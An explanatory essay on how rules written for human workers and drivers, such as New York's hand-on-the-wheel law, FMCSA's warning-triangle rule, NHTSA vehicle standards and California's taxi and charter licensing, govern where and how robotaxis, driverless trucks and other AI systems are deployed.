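# How regulations not written for AI steer where and how AI is deployed

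## Rules not written for AI that decide how AI is used

A decades-old New York law requires drivers to keep at least one hand on the steering wheel while the vehicle is moving. Legislators wrote it for human drivers, but it has kept driverless taxis off the state's roads, according to Movemnt's *New York governor gives the green light to robotaxis in state address*.

Many of the rules that govern artificial intelligence (AI) in practice were written on the assumption that people would do the work. An AI system that drives a car, reads a scan or drafts a contract enters a line of work that governments already regulated through traffic codes, taxi permits, professional licences, labour law, data protection and insurance rules. Few of these rules mention AI, but together they do much to determine where companies may deploy it, in what form, and with how many people on hand. The White House has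 asked the public which of them hinder AI.

### Incidental, AI-specific and repurposed law

Incidental regulation means a rule that lawmakers made for another purpose, usually before modern AI existed, but that still affects how people may use AI. The steering-wheel rule is a clear example. When the New York State Senate (2016) announced that it had passed a bill to relax the rule, it described a law written long before anyone thought of automated vehicles.

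An AI-specific law is one whose stated subject is AI. The best-known is the European Union's AI Act, which places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025, *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*). The paper also cites a 2024 Colorado statute that sets requirements for "high-risk" systems across many fields.

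Repurposed law is general law that officials deliberately apply to AI. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department used export controls, which govern transfers of sensitive technology, to require the AI company Anthropic to get approval before foreign nationals could use two of its models. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the step as unprecedented.

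Repurposed law differs from incidental regulation in that someone has decided to apply it to AI. New York's steering-wheel rule stopped robotaxis without anyone there having to form a view about them, whereas export controls reached Anthropic's models because an official chose to apply them. A statute can therefore move from one category to the other without any change to its wording.

### What the law reserves to humans

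Incidental regulation often bites on AI because it reserves something to a human being. Rinehart (2026), in *Human-by-Law*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, lists five things that a rule may settle in favour of people:

- Who may act. Some activities require a licence, and a machine cannot qualify for one. Rinehart regards this as the strongest form of exclusion. He cites a federal court that upheld a North Carolina restriction on drone operators, on the ground that their maps and models amounted to surveying, which the state reserves to licence holders.
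- Who must be present. Freight trains in the United States must carry two crew members, while European countries have gone down to one.
- Who decides. An AI system may summarise all the evidence about a patient, but a doctor must make the final diagnosis.
- Who controls the machine. Pilots often fly on automated systems, and a commercial airliner must still have a pilot and a copilot.
- Who bears responsibility. A broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities for itself and for clients, must supervise its trading algorithms.

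Rules about who may act, who decides and who answers for the result overlap a good deal in practice. In India, one rule settles all three by allowing only a human chartered accountant to certify a company's financial statements. AI can draft the numbers, but *sign-off*, the formal approval by a responsible person, stays with the accountant. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) attributes this to the severe professional and legal liability for a wrong certificate. India's Motor Vehicles Act of 1988 is more like New York's rule, since it requires a vehicle to remain under the "effective control" of its driver at all times.

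Licensing alone applies to a large share of jobs. Rinehart puts the share that require formal certification at around a fifth. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation, puts the licensed share of the US workforce at 25 percent in 2020, up from 5 percent in 1960. Both figures count workers, though, and a licensed nurse or engineer spends part of the day on tasks that anyone may lawfully do. The share of work that the law bars machines from doing is therefore probably smaller, but neither Rinehart nor R Street estimates it.

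Recent rules can also constrain AI incidentally. Rinehart mentions that Rhode Island now requires grocery stores with self-checkouts to keep at least one staffed checkout for every three self-checkouts. The law is about shop staffing, but the ratio would still constrain a grocer that put an AI system in charge of the self-checkout lanes.

Rinehart's list also leaves out rules that steer AI without favouring people over it. A data protection rule that limits which records a company may process applies whether a clerk or a model reads them. An insurer's refusal to cover a certain risk can stop a deployment without reserving the work for anyone.

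### Four effects on AI

Rules are easier to sort by their effect on AI than by what they demand. A rule can block a use of AI. It can add a human to a system that would otherwise run without one, as the crew requirement would on an automated freight train. It can move the use to another place or to a product that falls under a lighter rule. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) worries that premature regulation of technology channels innovation into fields that are merely "more legally tolerable". A rule can also give regulators information, because permits and licences tend to come with a duty to report.

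One rule can have several of these effects, and all four have turned up around New York's. No company had approval to run a driverless service anywhere in the state in September 2026, as Jefferson (2026), in *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*, reported. Waymo, the robotaxi company that belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, could test its cars in New York City only under a permit and with a driver behind the wheel. Along the way it submitted 10 reports and met the city's transportation department more than 20 times, according to Khalifeh (2026), in *Are Tesla’s Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?*

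Tesla took another route. It offers driverless rides in Texas, California and Florida, in Cybercabs that have no steering wheel. The Cybercabs it is testing in New York do have one, and a person sits in the driver's seat. Because that person must pay attention and be ready to take over, the city classes the system as driver assistance, for which Tesla needs no permit. City officials contacted the company only after spotting the cars on the street. So the lighter category also cost the city the information that it had been getting from Waymo. (Whether New York's rules pushed driverless service towards other states, or the companies would have started there anyway, is more than the history of one state can settle.)

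The old rule does not account for all of this. The testing permits exist because New York enacted a temporary, AI-specific exception for automated vehicles in 2017. FleetOwner's *New York approves one year autonomous vehicle pilot program* lists its original conditions, which included a licensed driver, at least $5 million of insurance and supervision by the state police. The exception set the terms on which companies could get around the old rule's prohibition, and without that prohibition the state would have had much less leverage to impose them.

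### Case oversight and system oversight

People who call for human oversight of AI may mean either of two things. In case oversight, a person checks an individual AI decision or action. In system oversight, public authorities or outside assessors examine and constrain an AI system and its developer.

A 2026 Washington state law is a clear example of case oversight, because it requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny someone a healthcare benefit. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (Khan, 2026) surveys this law and many other recent measures, which differ widely in what they require of the person involved. A 2025 Virginia law requires only "human involvement" in critical criminal justice decisions. A federal bill would give healthcare workers the right to override a clinical system's output when their professional judgement favours doing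 so. A California bill on hiring, firing and promotion would go further by requiring the reviewer to gather independent evidence about the worker, so that agreeing with the system would take some effort.

Lawmakers turn to this kind of check most readily when the stakes are high. In *Automation Rights*, the legal scholar Orly Lobel (2024) finds this puzzling because she sees significant evidence that automation works well in high-stakes fields such as health care and transportation. She objects to requiring oversight of individual cases by reflex, but her objection leaves open how closely public authorities should examine the systems themselves.

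A June 2026 US executive order is an example of system oversight. According to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), the order set up a voluntary framework under which developers of certain advanced models may give the government access before release, for up to 30 days of cybersecurity and national-security review. The order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing. Reviewers do not look at what the model later does for a particular customer.

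System oversight and case oversight can be combined in one scheme. NYC DOT's *Autonomous Vehicles in New York City* describes a permit process in which officials review the applicant's technology, testing plan, operator training and general approach to safety, which is a modest form of system oversight. State law also requires an operator in each test vehicle, ready to take control, which is case oversight in real time.

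Physician review and model testing cannot replace each other. If an insurer's model wrongly denies one in twenty claims of a certain type, a physician reviewing a single denial may correct that error but cannot tell from one patient's file that it is part of a pattern. An assessor who tests the model may well find the pattern, but that does not help the patient whose claim is under review now.

Rules not written for AI tend towards case oversight, since many of them exist to make a particular person answerable for a particular act. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) describes a resulting problem with professional licences. A licence certifies one person's judgment, but licensing rules do not define what it certifies when a model has supplied the substance of a diagnosis or audit opinion. Current AI legislation does not close this gap, because it regulates AI systems and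 not the link between credentials and judgment. One remedy in the paper is to certify the combined workflow of the professional and the model, which would bring licensing much closer to system oversight.

There is a dispute about what oversight of AI systems should examine. Wang and colleagues argue that general-purpose models make poor regulatory targets because the same model can screen job applicants, draft legal documents and write children's stories, and these uses raise different concerns under different bodies of law. Rules for the model itself can only address features that all the uses share, such as its size or the computing power behind it, and so are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". They would regulate uses and impacts instead. This is persuasive for hiring or lending, where the harm depends on the setting, but less so for hazards that exist whoever deploys the model,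 such as the advanced cyber capabilities singled out in the June executive order.

### Two hard cases

Some laws and bills explicitly extend an old licence requirement to AI. A 2026 Rhode Island law allows AI to support the delivery of mental healthcare but not to replace therapeutic functions. An Illinois nursing bill lists tasks that AI could not perform, including nursing assessments, care plans, and decisions on triage and discharge. The content of these measures comes from professional licensing, but they are AI-specific because they name AI, while the older licence requirements remain incidental regulation. A law like Rhode Island's is therefore evidence of what legislators now want, but it provides little evidence of how far the old rules were already steering AI by accident.

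The New York State Senate's *Take the Wheel Act* (2026) is harder to classify. According to its title, the bill would require a driver to "be present in all motor vehicles operated for hire", which sounds like any other staffing rule. But comments by its sponsor, Luis Sepulveda, leave little doubt that it is aimed at driverless taxis. He told Streetsblog Empire State that he had nothing against the technology but could not support something that would leave so many people without an income (*Bill Watch Bronx Pols Push to Kill Waymo Before It Can Grow*). That aim makes the bill AI-specific law, whether or not its title mentions driverless taxis, though the same words passed in 1971 would have been incidental regulation.

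Product liability law is technology-neutral, making the maker of a defective product liable for the injuries it causes, whatever the product is. Dickinson argues that courts can apply such law to AI more or less as it stands. Product liability covers a crash caused by a self-driving car's flawed design or programming, while negligence covers one caused by the human driver of a semi-autonomous car. He argues that defamation law can likewise apply to a chatbot, since liability depends on publication and fault and has never required a human author.

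Product liability counts as incidental regulation, although "made for another purpose" describes it awkwardly, since it exists to deal with injuries from products, including AI products. The doctrine took shape before modern AI, it makes some AI deployments expensive, and despite its neutral wording it assumes human actors. Dickinson concedes this when he writes, borrowing from the legal scholar David Vladeck, that the framework works where harm can "fairly be attributed to some act or omission by a human". In his example, a car swerves to avoid an obstacle that is not there. The cause might be a coding choice, the training data or an interaction between subsystems, and the injured person may be unable to prove which. Courts could then leave the injured person to bear the loss, or impose liability without proof of fault, as they already do for manufacturing defects. If a court chose strict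 liability for AI in particular, that would be repurposed law.

Dickinson prefers general doctrines like these to statutes about particular machines. One of his cautionary examples is a 1901 Minnesota law that required licensed attendants to operate elevators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. The law was written for the elevators of its time, but it would have applied incidentally to any later elevator that could run without an operator. Something similar is already happening to AI-specific law. Wang and colleagues point to a New Mexico measure, HB 60, that calls for disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind a system's outputs. That requirement makes sense for a credit-scoring program with a known list of inputs, but very little sense for a general-purpose model.

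## Traffic and vehicle rules that assume a human driver

Regulators describe self-driving vehicles using the scale in J3016, a standard published by the engineering body SAE International. The scale runs from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the system can drive anywhere a person could. Most of the legal problems concern Levels 2 and 4.

At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed at the same time, but a person must supervise it throughout and take over when it makes a mistake. That person is still the driver, so traffic law applies much as it would in an older car. At Level 4, the system drives itself within set limits, called its operational design domain, such as certain roads in certain weather. If something fails inside those limits, the system must bring the vehicle to a safe stop without help. Nobody needs to watch the road, and the vehicle may be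 empty.

The levels describe who is responsible for the driving and indicate little about how well the system drives. A car that can cross a whole city without its driver touching anything is still Level 2 if its maker expects the driver to be watching.

Older road rules work well enough for Level 2 driving automation. At Level 4, a rule that requires "the driver" to do something may not apply to anyone.

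### Three triangles on the shoulder

When a commercial truck stops on a US highway or its shoulder for anything other than an ordinary traffic stop, the driver must switch on the hazard flashers and put out warning devices, usually three reflective triangles, as soon as possible and within ten minutes at most. According to Land Line's *Aurora deployment prompts questions about warning device regulation* (2025), one triangle goes about 10 feet from the truck on the traffic side, another 100 feet from it towards approaching traffic, and the third 100 feet from it in the other direction. The rule gives these distances in paces as well as feet, so its drafters almost certainly had a human driver in mind.

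A Level 4 truck with nobody on board can pull over and flash its lights, but no one is there to walk 40 paces along the shoulder and set out a warning triangle, as federal rules require. Waymo and the trucking company Aurora told the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates truck safety, that complying with this rule was not feasible for a truck without a human. They asked the agency to let driverless trucks use flashing amber beacons on the cab instead. Their request also covered "similarly situated companies" and any arrangement of beacons that worked about as well.

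FMCSA may grant an exemption only if the result is likely to be at least as safe as the rule. It refused the application in December 2024, and *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024) sets out its reasons. The applicants had not specified what the beacons would be or where they would sit on the cab. They had offered no evidence on how they would keep the lights working if the power failed, and they had not given the agency a good way to monitor what happened on the road. FMCSA also rarely grants exemptions to a whole industry, and this one would have covered "unspecified carriers using unspecified equipment on unspecified vehicles".

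The agency also found the test evidence thin. For Waymo, researchers at Virginia Tech had 48 people drive past a stopped truck on a test track. In daylight, just after a curve, all 12 drivers who met the truck with triangles detected it, compared with 9 of the 12 who met it with beacons. Aurora ran a larger test, parking a truck beside Interstate 45 in Texas and using sensors to record how more than 7,000 passing vehicles reacted. It tested eight scenarios: a straight stretch, a left curve, a right curve and the far side of a hill crest, each by day and by night. In each scenario it used beacons for eight minutes and then triangles for eight minutes, so the beacons were in use for only about 64 minutes in total.

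Overall, a slightly higher share of motorists responded to the beacons than to the triangles. But the beacons drew a weaker response in five of the eight scenarios: the left curve and straight road by day, and the crest, right curve and straight road by night. FMCSA accepted that the differences were small but would not treat a device that did worse in most scenarios as equal to the one it would replace.

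Neither company had measured how drivers react to a stopped truck with no warning device. Without that baseline, it is hard to know whether drivers were responding to the beacons, the triangles or the truck itself.

The beacons' position on the truck is another disadvantage. If a driver can see a triangle and a beacon from equally far away, the triangle gives at least 100 feet more notice because it stands that far behind the truck. A car at 65 miles an hour covers that distance in about a second. Near a bend or a hilltop, a person can also place the triangle where approaching drivers will see it in time, while the beacon stays on the truck.

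The companies' other arguments were reasonable. Beacons can come on at once, while a driver may take the full ten minutes to set out triangles, which can blow away or fall over. Beacons also spare people a walk along a live highway, often at night or in bad weather. FMCSA agreed that this last benefit was promising, but pointed out that the application covered trucks with no driver aboard to protect.

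### From refusal to waiver

Aurora sued the agency, arguing that the refusal went against the evidence and lacked an adequate explanation. On April 27, 2025, with the triangle rule still in force, Aurora launched its first driverless truck on Interstate 45 between Dallas and Houston. Its chief executive rode in the back.

Aurora told Land Line, the magazine of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), that its trucks were "often" about ten minutes apart, so another truck with a person aboard could usually come and put out the warning triangles. The rule allows ten minutes in every case, so this plan did not ensure compliance every time. When Land Line asked FMCSA, the agency referred the magazine back to Aurora.

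The rule did not block driverless trucking, despite what the companies had said about feasibility. It added people to the operation, though they rode in other trucks. It also favoured busy routes where Aurora already had enough vehicles to keep one close by. The same arrangement would have been useless to a company starting out with a single truck on a remote highway.

In October 2025 FMCSA changed course and gave Aurora a waiver, a form of relief limited to three months. Aurora then planned to drop its lawsuit, according to Truck Drivers US. FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025) set much tighter terms than the companies had proposed. Trucks had to run mainly on Interstates and could not carry passengers or hazardous materials, pull double or triple trailers, or haul tanks. The warning beacons had to sit at least 100 inches above the ground, flash at a different rate from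 the hazard lights and have a backup power source. Other operators could join, as Kodiak Robotics did, by certifying under penalty of perjury that they had the beacons and would follow the terms.

The waiver also obliged each company to tell the regulator what was happening:

- It had to report, within five days, any crash that occurred while the beacons were on or should have been on, including the location, damage, injuries and deaths.
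- Within 30 days of the end of the term, it had to report how many trucks had used the waiver, how far they had travelled, and how often, for how long, where and why the beacons had come on, along with any malfunctions.
- If it concluded that the beacons were probably no longer as safe as the normal rule, it had five days to notify the agency.
- It had to meet FMCSA on request to answer questions about the data.

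This is much more than FMCSA learns from the triangle rule, which doesn't require anyone to report how triangles perform. The public learns less than the agency, because companies may mark their reports as confidential business information, which the agency then withholds as far as freedom-of-information law permits.

When Aurora applied for a longer exemption, it published some results from the first waiver, which ran from October 10, 2025 to January 9, 2026. According to FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), 34 trucks travelled over 500,000 miles in that period, and their beacons were on for a total of nearly 10 hours. Aurora reported no malfunctions and no collisions involving a truck stopped with its beacons on. By mid-April 2026, no company had reported a crash under the waivers.

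The ten hours matter more than the mileage because a beacon does nothing while the truck is moving. Ten hours is enough to catch lights that fail to come on, but far too little to show whether beacons prevent more collisions than triangles do, because 34 trucks using triangles would very probably also have gone ten hours without a collision.

### Why the regulator changed its mind

In an April 2026 letter to Aurora explaining the third waiver, FMCSA (2026) relied on the same two studies that it had found inadequate in 2024, but the scope of the request had changed. The waiver named its users, specified the equipment and required reports, which addressed most of the earlier objections.

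FMCSA gave two answers on the five scenarios where beacons did worse. It said the difference on straight roads was immaterial, at less than 0.4 percent, and that the trucks would meet curves and crests less often because they had to stay mainly on Interstates. But Aurora had run its test beside an Interstate, so the curves and the crest where beacons did worse were on an Interstate. The agency had noted in 2024 that the left curve in the test appeared to have a speed limit of 75 miles an hour, which suggests a gentle bend. Keeping to Interstates may make such places rarer, but it does not make beacons work better there.

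FMCSA also quoted one of its own notices from January 2025, which described as historically unresolved "whether the use of such [warning] devices improves traffic safety". The agency did not know how large any safety benefit from the triangles was, even though the rule requiring them had held up an industry's request, led to a lawsuit and sent trucks with people aboard to help trucks without them.

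This uncertainty hurt the companies in 2024 and helped them in 2026, though the legal test both times was a level of safety equal to or greater than the rule's. In 2024 the applicants had to show that beacons were as good as triangles, and the data were too thin. In 2026 FMCSA reasoned that, without knowing how much safety the triangles provided, it could reasonably accept evidence that motorists notice beacons at a similar rate. I do not think either reading is absurd, but they cannot both be the natural way to apply the same test to the same studies. The presidency had changed hands between the two decisions, and the April letter lists promoting innovation and enabling commercial deployment among its public-interest reasons.

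By law, such waivers are for unique events. FMCSA argued that no truck had run before without a driver who could put out warning triangles. That argument was harder to maintain by the third consecutive waiver, almost a year after Aurora's launch. FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements Terms and Conditions*, which covered the second term, had already promised another renewal unless a company broke the terms or a safety problem emerged. FMCSA lists the last waiver as running from July 10 to October 9, 2026.

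### The five-year exemption

By then FMCSA had a longer-lasting exemption in effect, which runs from October 7, 2026 to October 7, 2031. The agency published it in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on October 9 as document 2026-20734. *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks* (Cruz, 2026) summarises the terms. The exemption covers Aurora and any other company with equivalent Level 4 trucks that notifies the agency in writing and shows that it meets the conditions. The trucks still may not carry passengers or hazardous materials.

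The beacons must now come on within five minutes, instead of the ten allowed under the waivers. Companies must still report relevant crashes within five days, but they now file a general report once a year instead of after every three-month waiver term. Routine reports therefore became less frequent just as the number of trucks was expected to grow. Aurora had told FMCSA in its application that it owned 109 heavy trucks, expected to have more than 200 with Level 4 systems by the end of 2026, and might have thousands within five years.

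Autonomous trucking companies welcomed the decision, while OOIDA, which represents truckers, questioned its safety (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*). Truckers have an obvious interest in trucks needing drivers, and the companies have an interest in removing them, partly because federal limits on drivers' hours keep a human-driven truck parked for much of the day. But OOIDA's objection that the evidence did not reflect the full range of weather, lighting, traffic and road conditions is close to what FMCSA itself wrote in 2024.

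The Texas Trucking Association supported Aurora and suggested that beacons might one day be an option for every truck, an idea Aurora had also raised, according to comments collected by CDLLife. The idea is a fair test of the agency's reasoning. If beacons are as safe as triangles, the case for allowing them is stronger for a human driver who breaks down at night than for a driverless truck, because the human would otherwise have to walk along the road.

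These exemptions take the place of rules that do not exist yet. FMCSA was already working on general rules for automated trucks when it refused the first application in 2024. In September 2026 the Department of Transportation was still outlining plans for driverless-truck regulations (Lockridge, 2026, *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking*).

### New York and the hand on the wheel

States could not enforce conflicting rules against interstate trucks that relied on the truckers' waivers. Robotaxi companies have no similar way around New York's restrictions, which come from the state's own traffic law.

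The hand-on-the-wheel rule dates from 1971, when people had little reason to think it would apply to automated driving. In 2017, legislators created an exception as a one-year pilot but left the rule in place, so companies could test only while the legislature kept extending the exception, and only with a driver.

Waymo tested in New York City on those terms, but it wanted to run a driverless service. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting companies run commercial robotaxis in the state outside New York City. She withdrew the proposal in February for lack of support in the legislature. Waymo's testing permit has since lapsed. Even with a change to the traffic law, the company would have needed separate permission to carry paying passengers.

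The city, meanwhile, considered Tesla's Cybercabs Level 2 because a driver supervised them, so they needed no permit. This makes sense, since many private cars already have similar driver assistance and the city could hardly issue a testing permit for each. The supervising driver also remains responsible for the driving, as the 1971 law assumes.

Critics also had a point. The journalist Khalifeh's article on the Cybercabs appeared under the question of whether they were racing past the city's regulators. A Waymo test car and a Cybercab look much the same from the pavement because each drives itself while a person sits ready to intervene. J3016 classifies a system by what its designers intend it to do, so a Level 4 prototype stays at Level 4 even with a safety driver behind the wheel. On that view, the New York Cybercabs were prototypes of the driverless service that Tesla already runs elsewhere,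 and the steering wheel and supervisor were temporary, for the test.

Tesla's choice is an example of reclassification, which means describing or designing a product so that it falls under a lighter rule. Tesla may have chosen the lighter category to avoid the permit or because its software still needed supervision, but the city lost the same information either way. After Waymo's permit lapsed, officials no longer had formal authority over either company through the permit system.

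A better city rule might ask companies to report on any vehicle they test that is meant for driverless service, regardless of who sits in the front seat. That would cover the Cybercab but not an ordinary commuter using lane-keeping assistance.

### Steering wheels, pedals and federal standards

A state that welcomes robotaxis cannot decide on its own whether a car may lack a steering wheel, because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets the federal safety standards for new vehicles. Many of these standards assume a human driver in the front seat. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) lists mirrors, foot pedals, manual gear shifts, steering wheels and front-facing seats among the features that the standards require in typical cars but that automated vehicles often do not need.

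A company that wants to leave out equipment that an NHTSA standard requires can ask for an exemption or wait for the agency to rewrite the standard. In July 2026 NHTSA gave Zoox, a robotaxi company that Amazon owns, a two-year exemption to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year commercially. It was the first commercial exemption for a robotaxi company. Zoox had received a narrower exemption for demonstrations in August 2025, and had since been giving free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco.

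Rewriting the standards takes longer, and the trade press has sometimes misreported its progress. On June 25, 2026, NHTSA began the process of removing the requirement for a manual brake control in vehicles that no human will ever drive. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026) reported this as though the agency had already dropped the rule. Popa (2026), in *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*, correctly called it a proposal. NHTSA's own announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, is also unclear because it opens by announcing the start of a rulemaking but then lists the "key updates" in the present tense, as if they were in force.

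A proposed rule is open for comment but not binding, so the old standard applies to carmakers until the agency issues a final rule.

| Measure | What it would do or does | Stage when announced |
|---|---|---|
| Zoox exemption | Allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years | In force from July 2026 |
| Standards 102, 103/104 and 110 | Update rules on gear shifting, windscreen wiping and defrosting, and tyre placards | Proposals, as of June 2026 |
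| Standard 135 | Removes the manual brake control where no human will drive | Proposal, June 2026 |
| Controls and displays, mirrors, stability control, sun visors | Update rules written around a human driver | Plans, as NHTSA described them to Reason in July 2026 |
| Identification lights and unnecessary manual controls | Permits blue-green lights that signal driverless operation and removes some controls | Proposal, October 2026 |

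The October proposal drew a complaint that it favoured Tesla. Carter (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, wrongly described Tesla as the only company with a car that has no steering wheel; Zoox's vehicle has none either. Three months earlier, an article in Reason had raised a concern about favouritism towards Zoox, because NHTSA planned an oversight structure that would "evolve as Zoox's technology advances". Both companies stand to gain from the changes, as would any later entrant with a similar design. Garner-Bunch (2026), in *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal*, presents the lights as a way for truckers to tell whether a nearby truck is driving itself.

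The brake-pedal proposal is a good example of how to update a rule of this kind. The existing standard sets both a purpose, stopping a car within a certain distance, and a means, a control that a person works by hand or foot. NHTSA would keep the stopping distances, drop the requirement for the control, and use a different test procedure for vehicles without one. It can do this with some confidence because stopping distance is easy to measure. FMCSA had no comparable measure for its warning triangles, so it had to compare two devices without knowing how much the older one helped.

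NHTSA expects that companies may no longer need individual exemptions once the new standards are final. Without exemptions, companies would no longer face the cap of 2,500 vehicles a year, and the agency would lose its chance to set conditions before they expand. NHTSA could still investigate defects and oversee recalls, but it mostly uses those powers after something has gone wrong.

The braking standard also covers only part of what a human driver used to do. It tests whether a car stops in time once the software applies the brakes, but not whether the software applies them when a child steps into the road. NHTSA is still developing standards to test that.

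## Taxi and hire-car licensing

A robotaxi that meets every federal safety standard still needs a passenger-carriage licence to carry paying passengers. Governments created these licences for cabs with human drivers.

### What the licence controls

Depending on the place, licensing rules set who may enter the trade, how many vehicles they may run, what they may charge, where they may pick up passengers and how much insurance they must carry. Airports usually require separate permission.

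New York's cap on fleet size is the best-known example. During the Depression, so many unemployed people took up cab driving that earnings collapsed and cabs clogged the streets, and in 1937 the city froze the number of taxi licences, known as medallions. A cap also protects the income of existing licence holders, who tend to defend it long after the original crisis has passed. Other controls protect passengers, who cannot inspect the brakes or look up the driver's record before getting into a cab on the street.

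Most governments regulate cabs that people hail more tightly than cars they book in advance, and robotaxis can fall under the looser rules. In California, local authorities license taxis, while the state licenses "charter-party carriers", a category that includes limousines and other prearranged car services. Passengers book robotaxis through an app, so the state treats the companies as charter-party carriers. Cities therefore lack the powers over robotaxis that they have over taxis. The charter rules do not cap fleet size or set fares.

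### Two agencies in California

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether an automated vehicle may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may carry passengers.

Few companies get through the first stage. According to a California State Assembly document, 36 companies have a DMV permit to test with a driver, six have received one to test without a driver, and Waymo is the only automated-vehicle company with a permit to deploy.

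At the second stage, the CPUC runs four programmes, which differ in whether a safety driver is in the car and whether the company may charge. Companies in the two pilot programmes must carry passengers free. In February 2022, the CPUC issued Waymo and Cruise the first permits to charge fares, with a safety driver present (CPUC, 2022). According to Inside Global Tech's *CPUC Issues Its First Autonomous Vehicle Drivered Deployment Permits* (2022), Cruise could operate on selected San Francisco streets from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. at up to 30 miles an hour, while Waymo could operate at any hour at up to 65. Neither could carry passengers in heavy fog or rain.

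To charge for rides in driverless cars, a company needs the DMV's deployment permit, insurance and a passenger safety plan. The plan must explain how passengers will find the right car, how they can reach the company during the ride, what happens if someone hostile approaches, and how all this works for passengers who are blind or use wheelchairs. A taxi driver handles most of this without a written plan. The CPUC also requires quarterly reports on operations.

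Whenever Waymo wants to carry passengers in a new area, it must go to the DMV first and then file an updated plan with the CPUC. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gives the dates:

| Area | DMV approval | Filed with CPUC | CPUC approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | Before filing | December 12, 2022 | August 10, 2023 |
| Parts of Los Angeles, more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 11, 2024 | January 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 |
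| San José and more of the Peninsula | March 17, 2025 | March 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 |
| More of Northern and Southern California | November 21, 2025 | January 28, 2026 | August 14, 2026 |

The latest expansion took Waymo from six counties to 18, where most Californians live, according to R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California* (2026). The CPUC took more than six months to approve it, compared with six to eight weeks for each of the previous two. In May 2026 its staff asked Waymo how it kept children from riding alone and how it would protect riders during a major disruption. Both questions concern passengers, and the DMV's road safety review might not have raised them. R Street still called the process fairly quick by the state's standards, and Waymo had itself taken more than two months to file after the DMV's approval. Waymo had hoped to open in San Diego in mid-2026,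 as CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reported, so the second permit probably delayed it by weeks rather than months.

### San Diego's objections

San Diego's transit agency, which also regulates the city's taxis, protested the expansion. It argued that stalled robotaxis could block its trolley tracks, as Waymo's cars had blocked streets in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025. It also said the service would harm the taxi trade and that local governments should have a say in whether robotaxis could operate in their areas. Its taxi advisory committee added that drivers subject to local rules would lose work to a competitor exempt from them.

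CPUC staff rejected all of this as outside the scope of their review, which covered only whether the passenger safety plan met the existing requirements. They sent the policy arguments to a separate rulemaking and the road-safety ones to the DMV. But the DMV had approved the area two months before Waymo filed the request that gave San Diego its chance to protest. Each agency's limits make sense on their own, but together they meant that no agency had a pending decision in which to consider the trolley question.

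In 2020 the commission refused to give cities a veto because it did not want a patchwork of local regulation. San Francisco's transport agencies asked it to rehear that decision (SFMTA, *Application of San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency*). Ride-hail workers and local officials raised the issue with the commission again in autumn 2026 (KQED, *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*). San Diego officials renewed their call for local control that November after an incident at a trolley station (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*).

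DMV rules adopted in April 2026 gave cities one narrow power over robotaxis, letting local officials use geofencing to limit their access to an area during an emergency. The rules also require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds (ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*).

Airports have far more control over robotaxis than cities do because of a rule about limousines. The charter rules have long required every carrier to get an airport's permission, and the commission kept that requirement for robotaxis. San Diego's airport can therefore keep Waymo away from its terminals, even though the city council cannot keep it off the streets.

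Other charter rules fit robotaxis badly. They require a 19-point vehicle inspection that covers the windscreen wipers, rear-view mirrors and speedometer. Zoox's purpose-built vehicle has none of these, so the company had to ask for an exemption. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal published in September, would remove the need for an exemption where a vehicle lacks the equipment and no other law requires it.

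### Tesla's charter permit

In August 2026, CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* listed Waymo with all four kinds of permit and Zoox with the two pilot permits, which explains why Zoox's rides in San Francisco were free. Tesla was not on the list, so it had no permission to carry passengers in an automated vehicle in California, with or without a fare. The list therefore does not support press accounts that include California with Texas and Florida among the states where Tesla gives driverless rides.

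In March 2025, Tesla had a DMV permit to test with a safety driver, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders*. This may be one source of the confusion. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that month that Tesla would need a charter permit, admission to the CPUC's automated-vehicle programme and further DMV permits before it could offer driverless taxis.

Tesla runs its California ride service under a charter-carrier permit. A person sits at the wheel of each car and supervises the software, so the state treats Tesla as an ordinary charter carrier, in the same category as a limousine firm. As in New York, Level 2 driver assistance puts the company under the lighter rule. Tesla can charge fares, which Zoox cannot, and does not have to file the passenger safety plan or quarterly reports that the CPUC requires of companies in its automated-vehicle programme.

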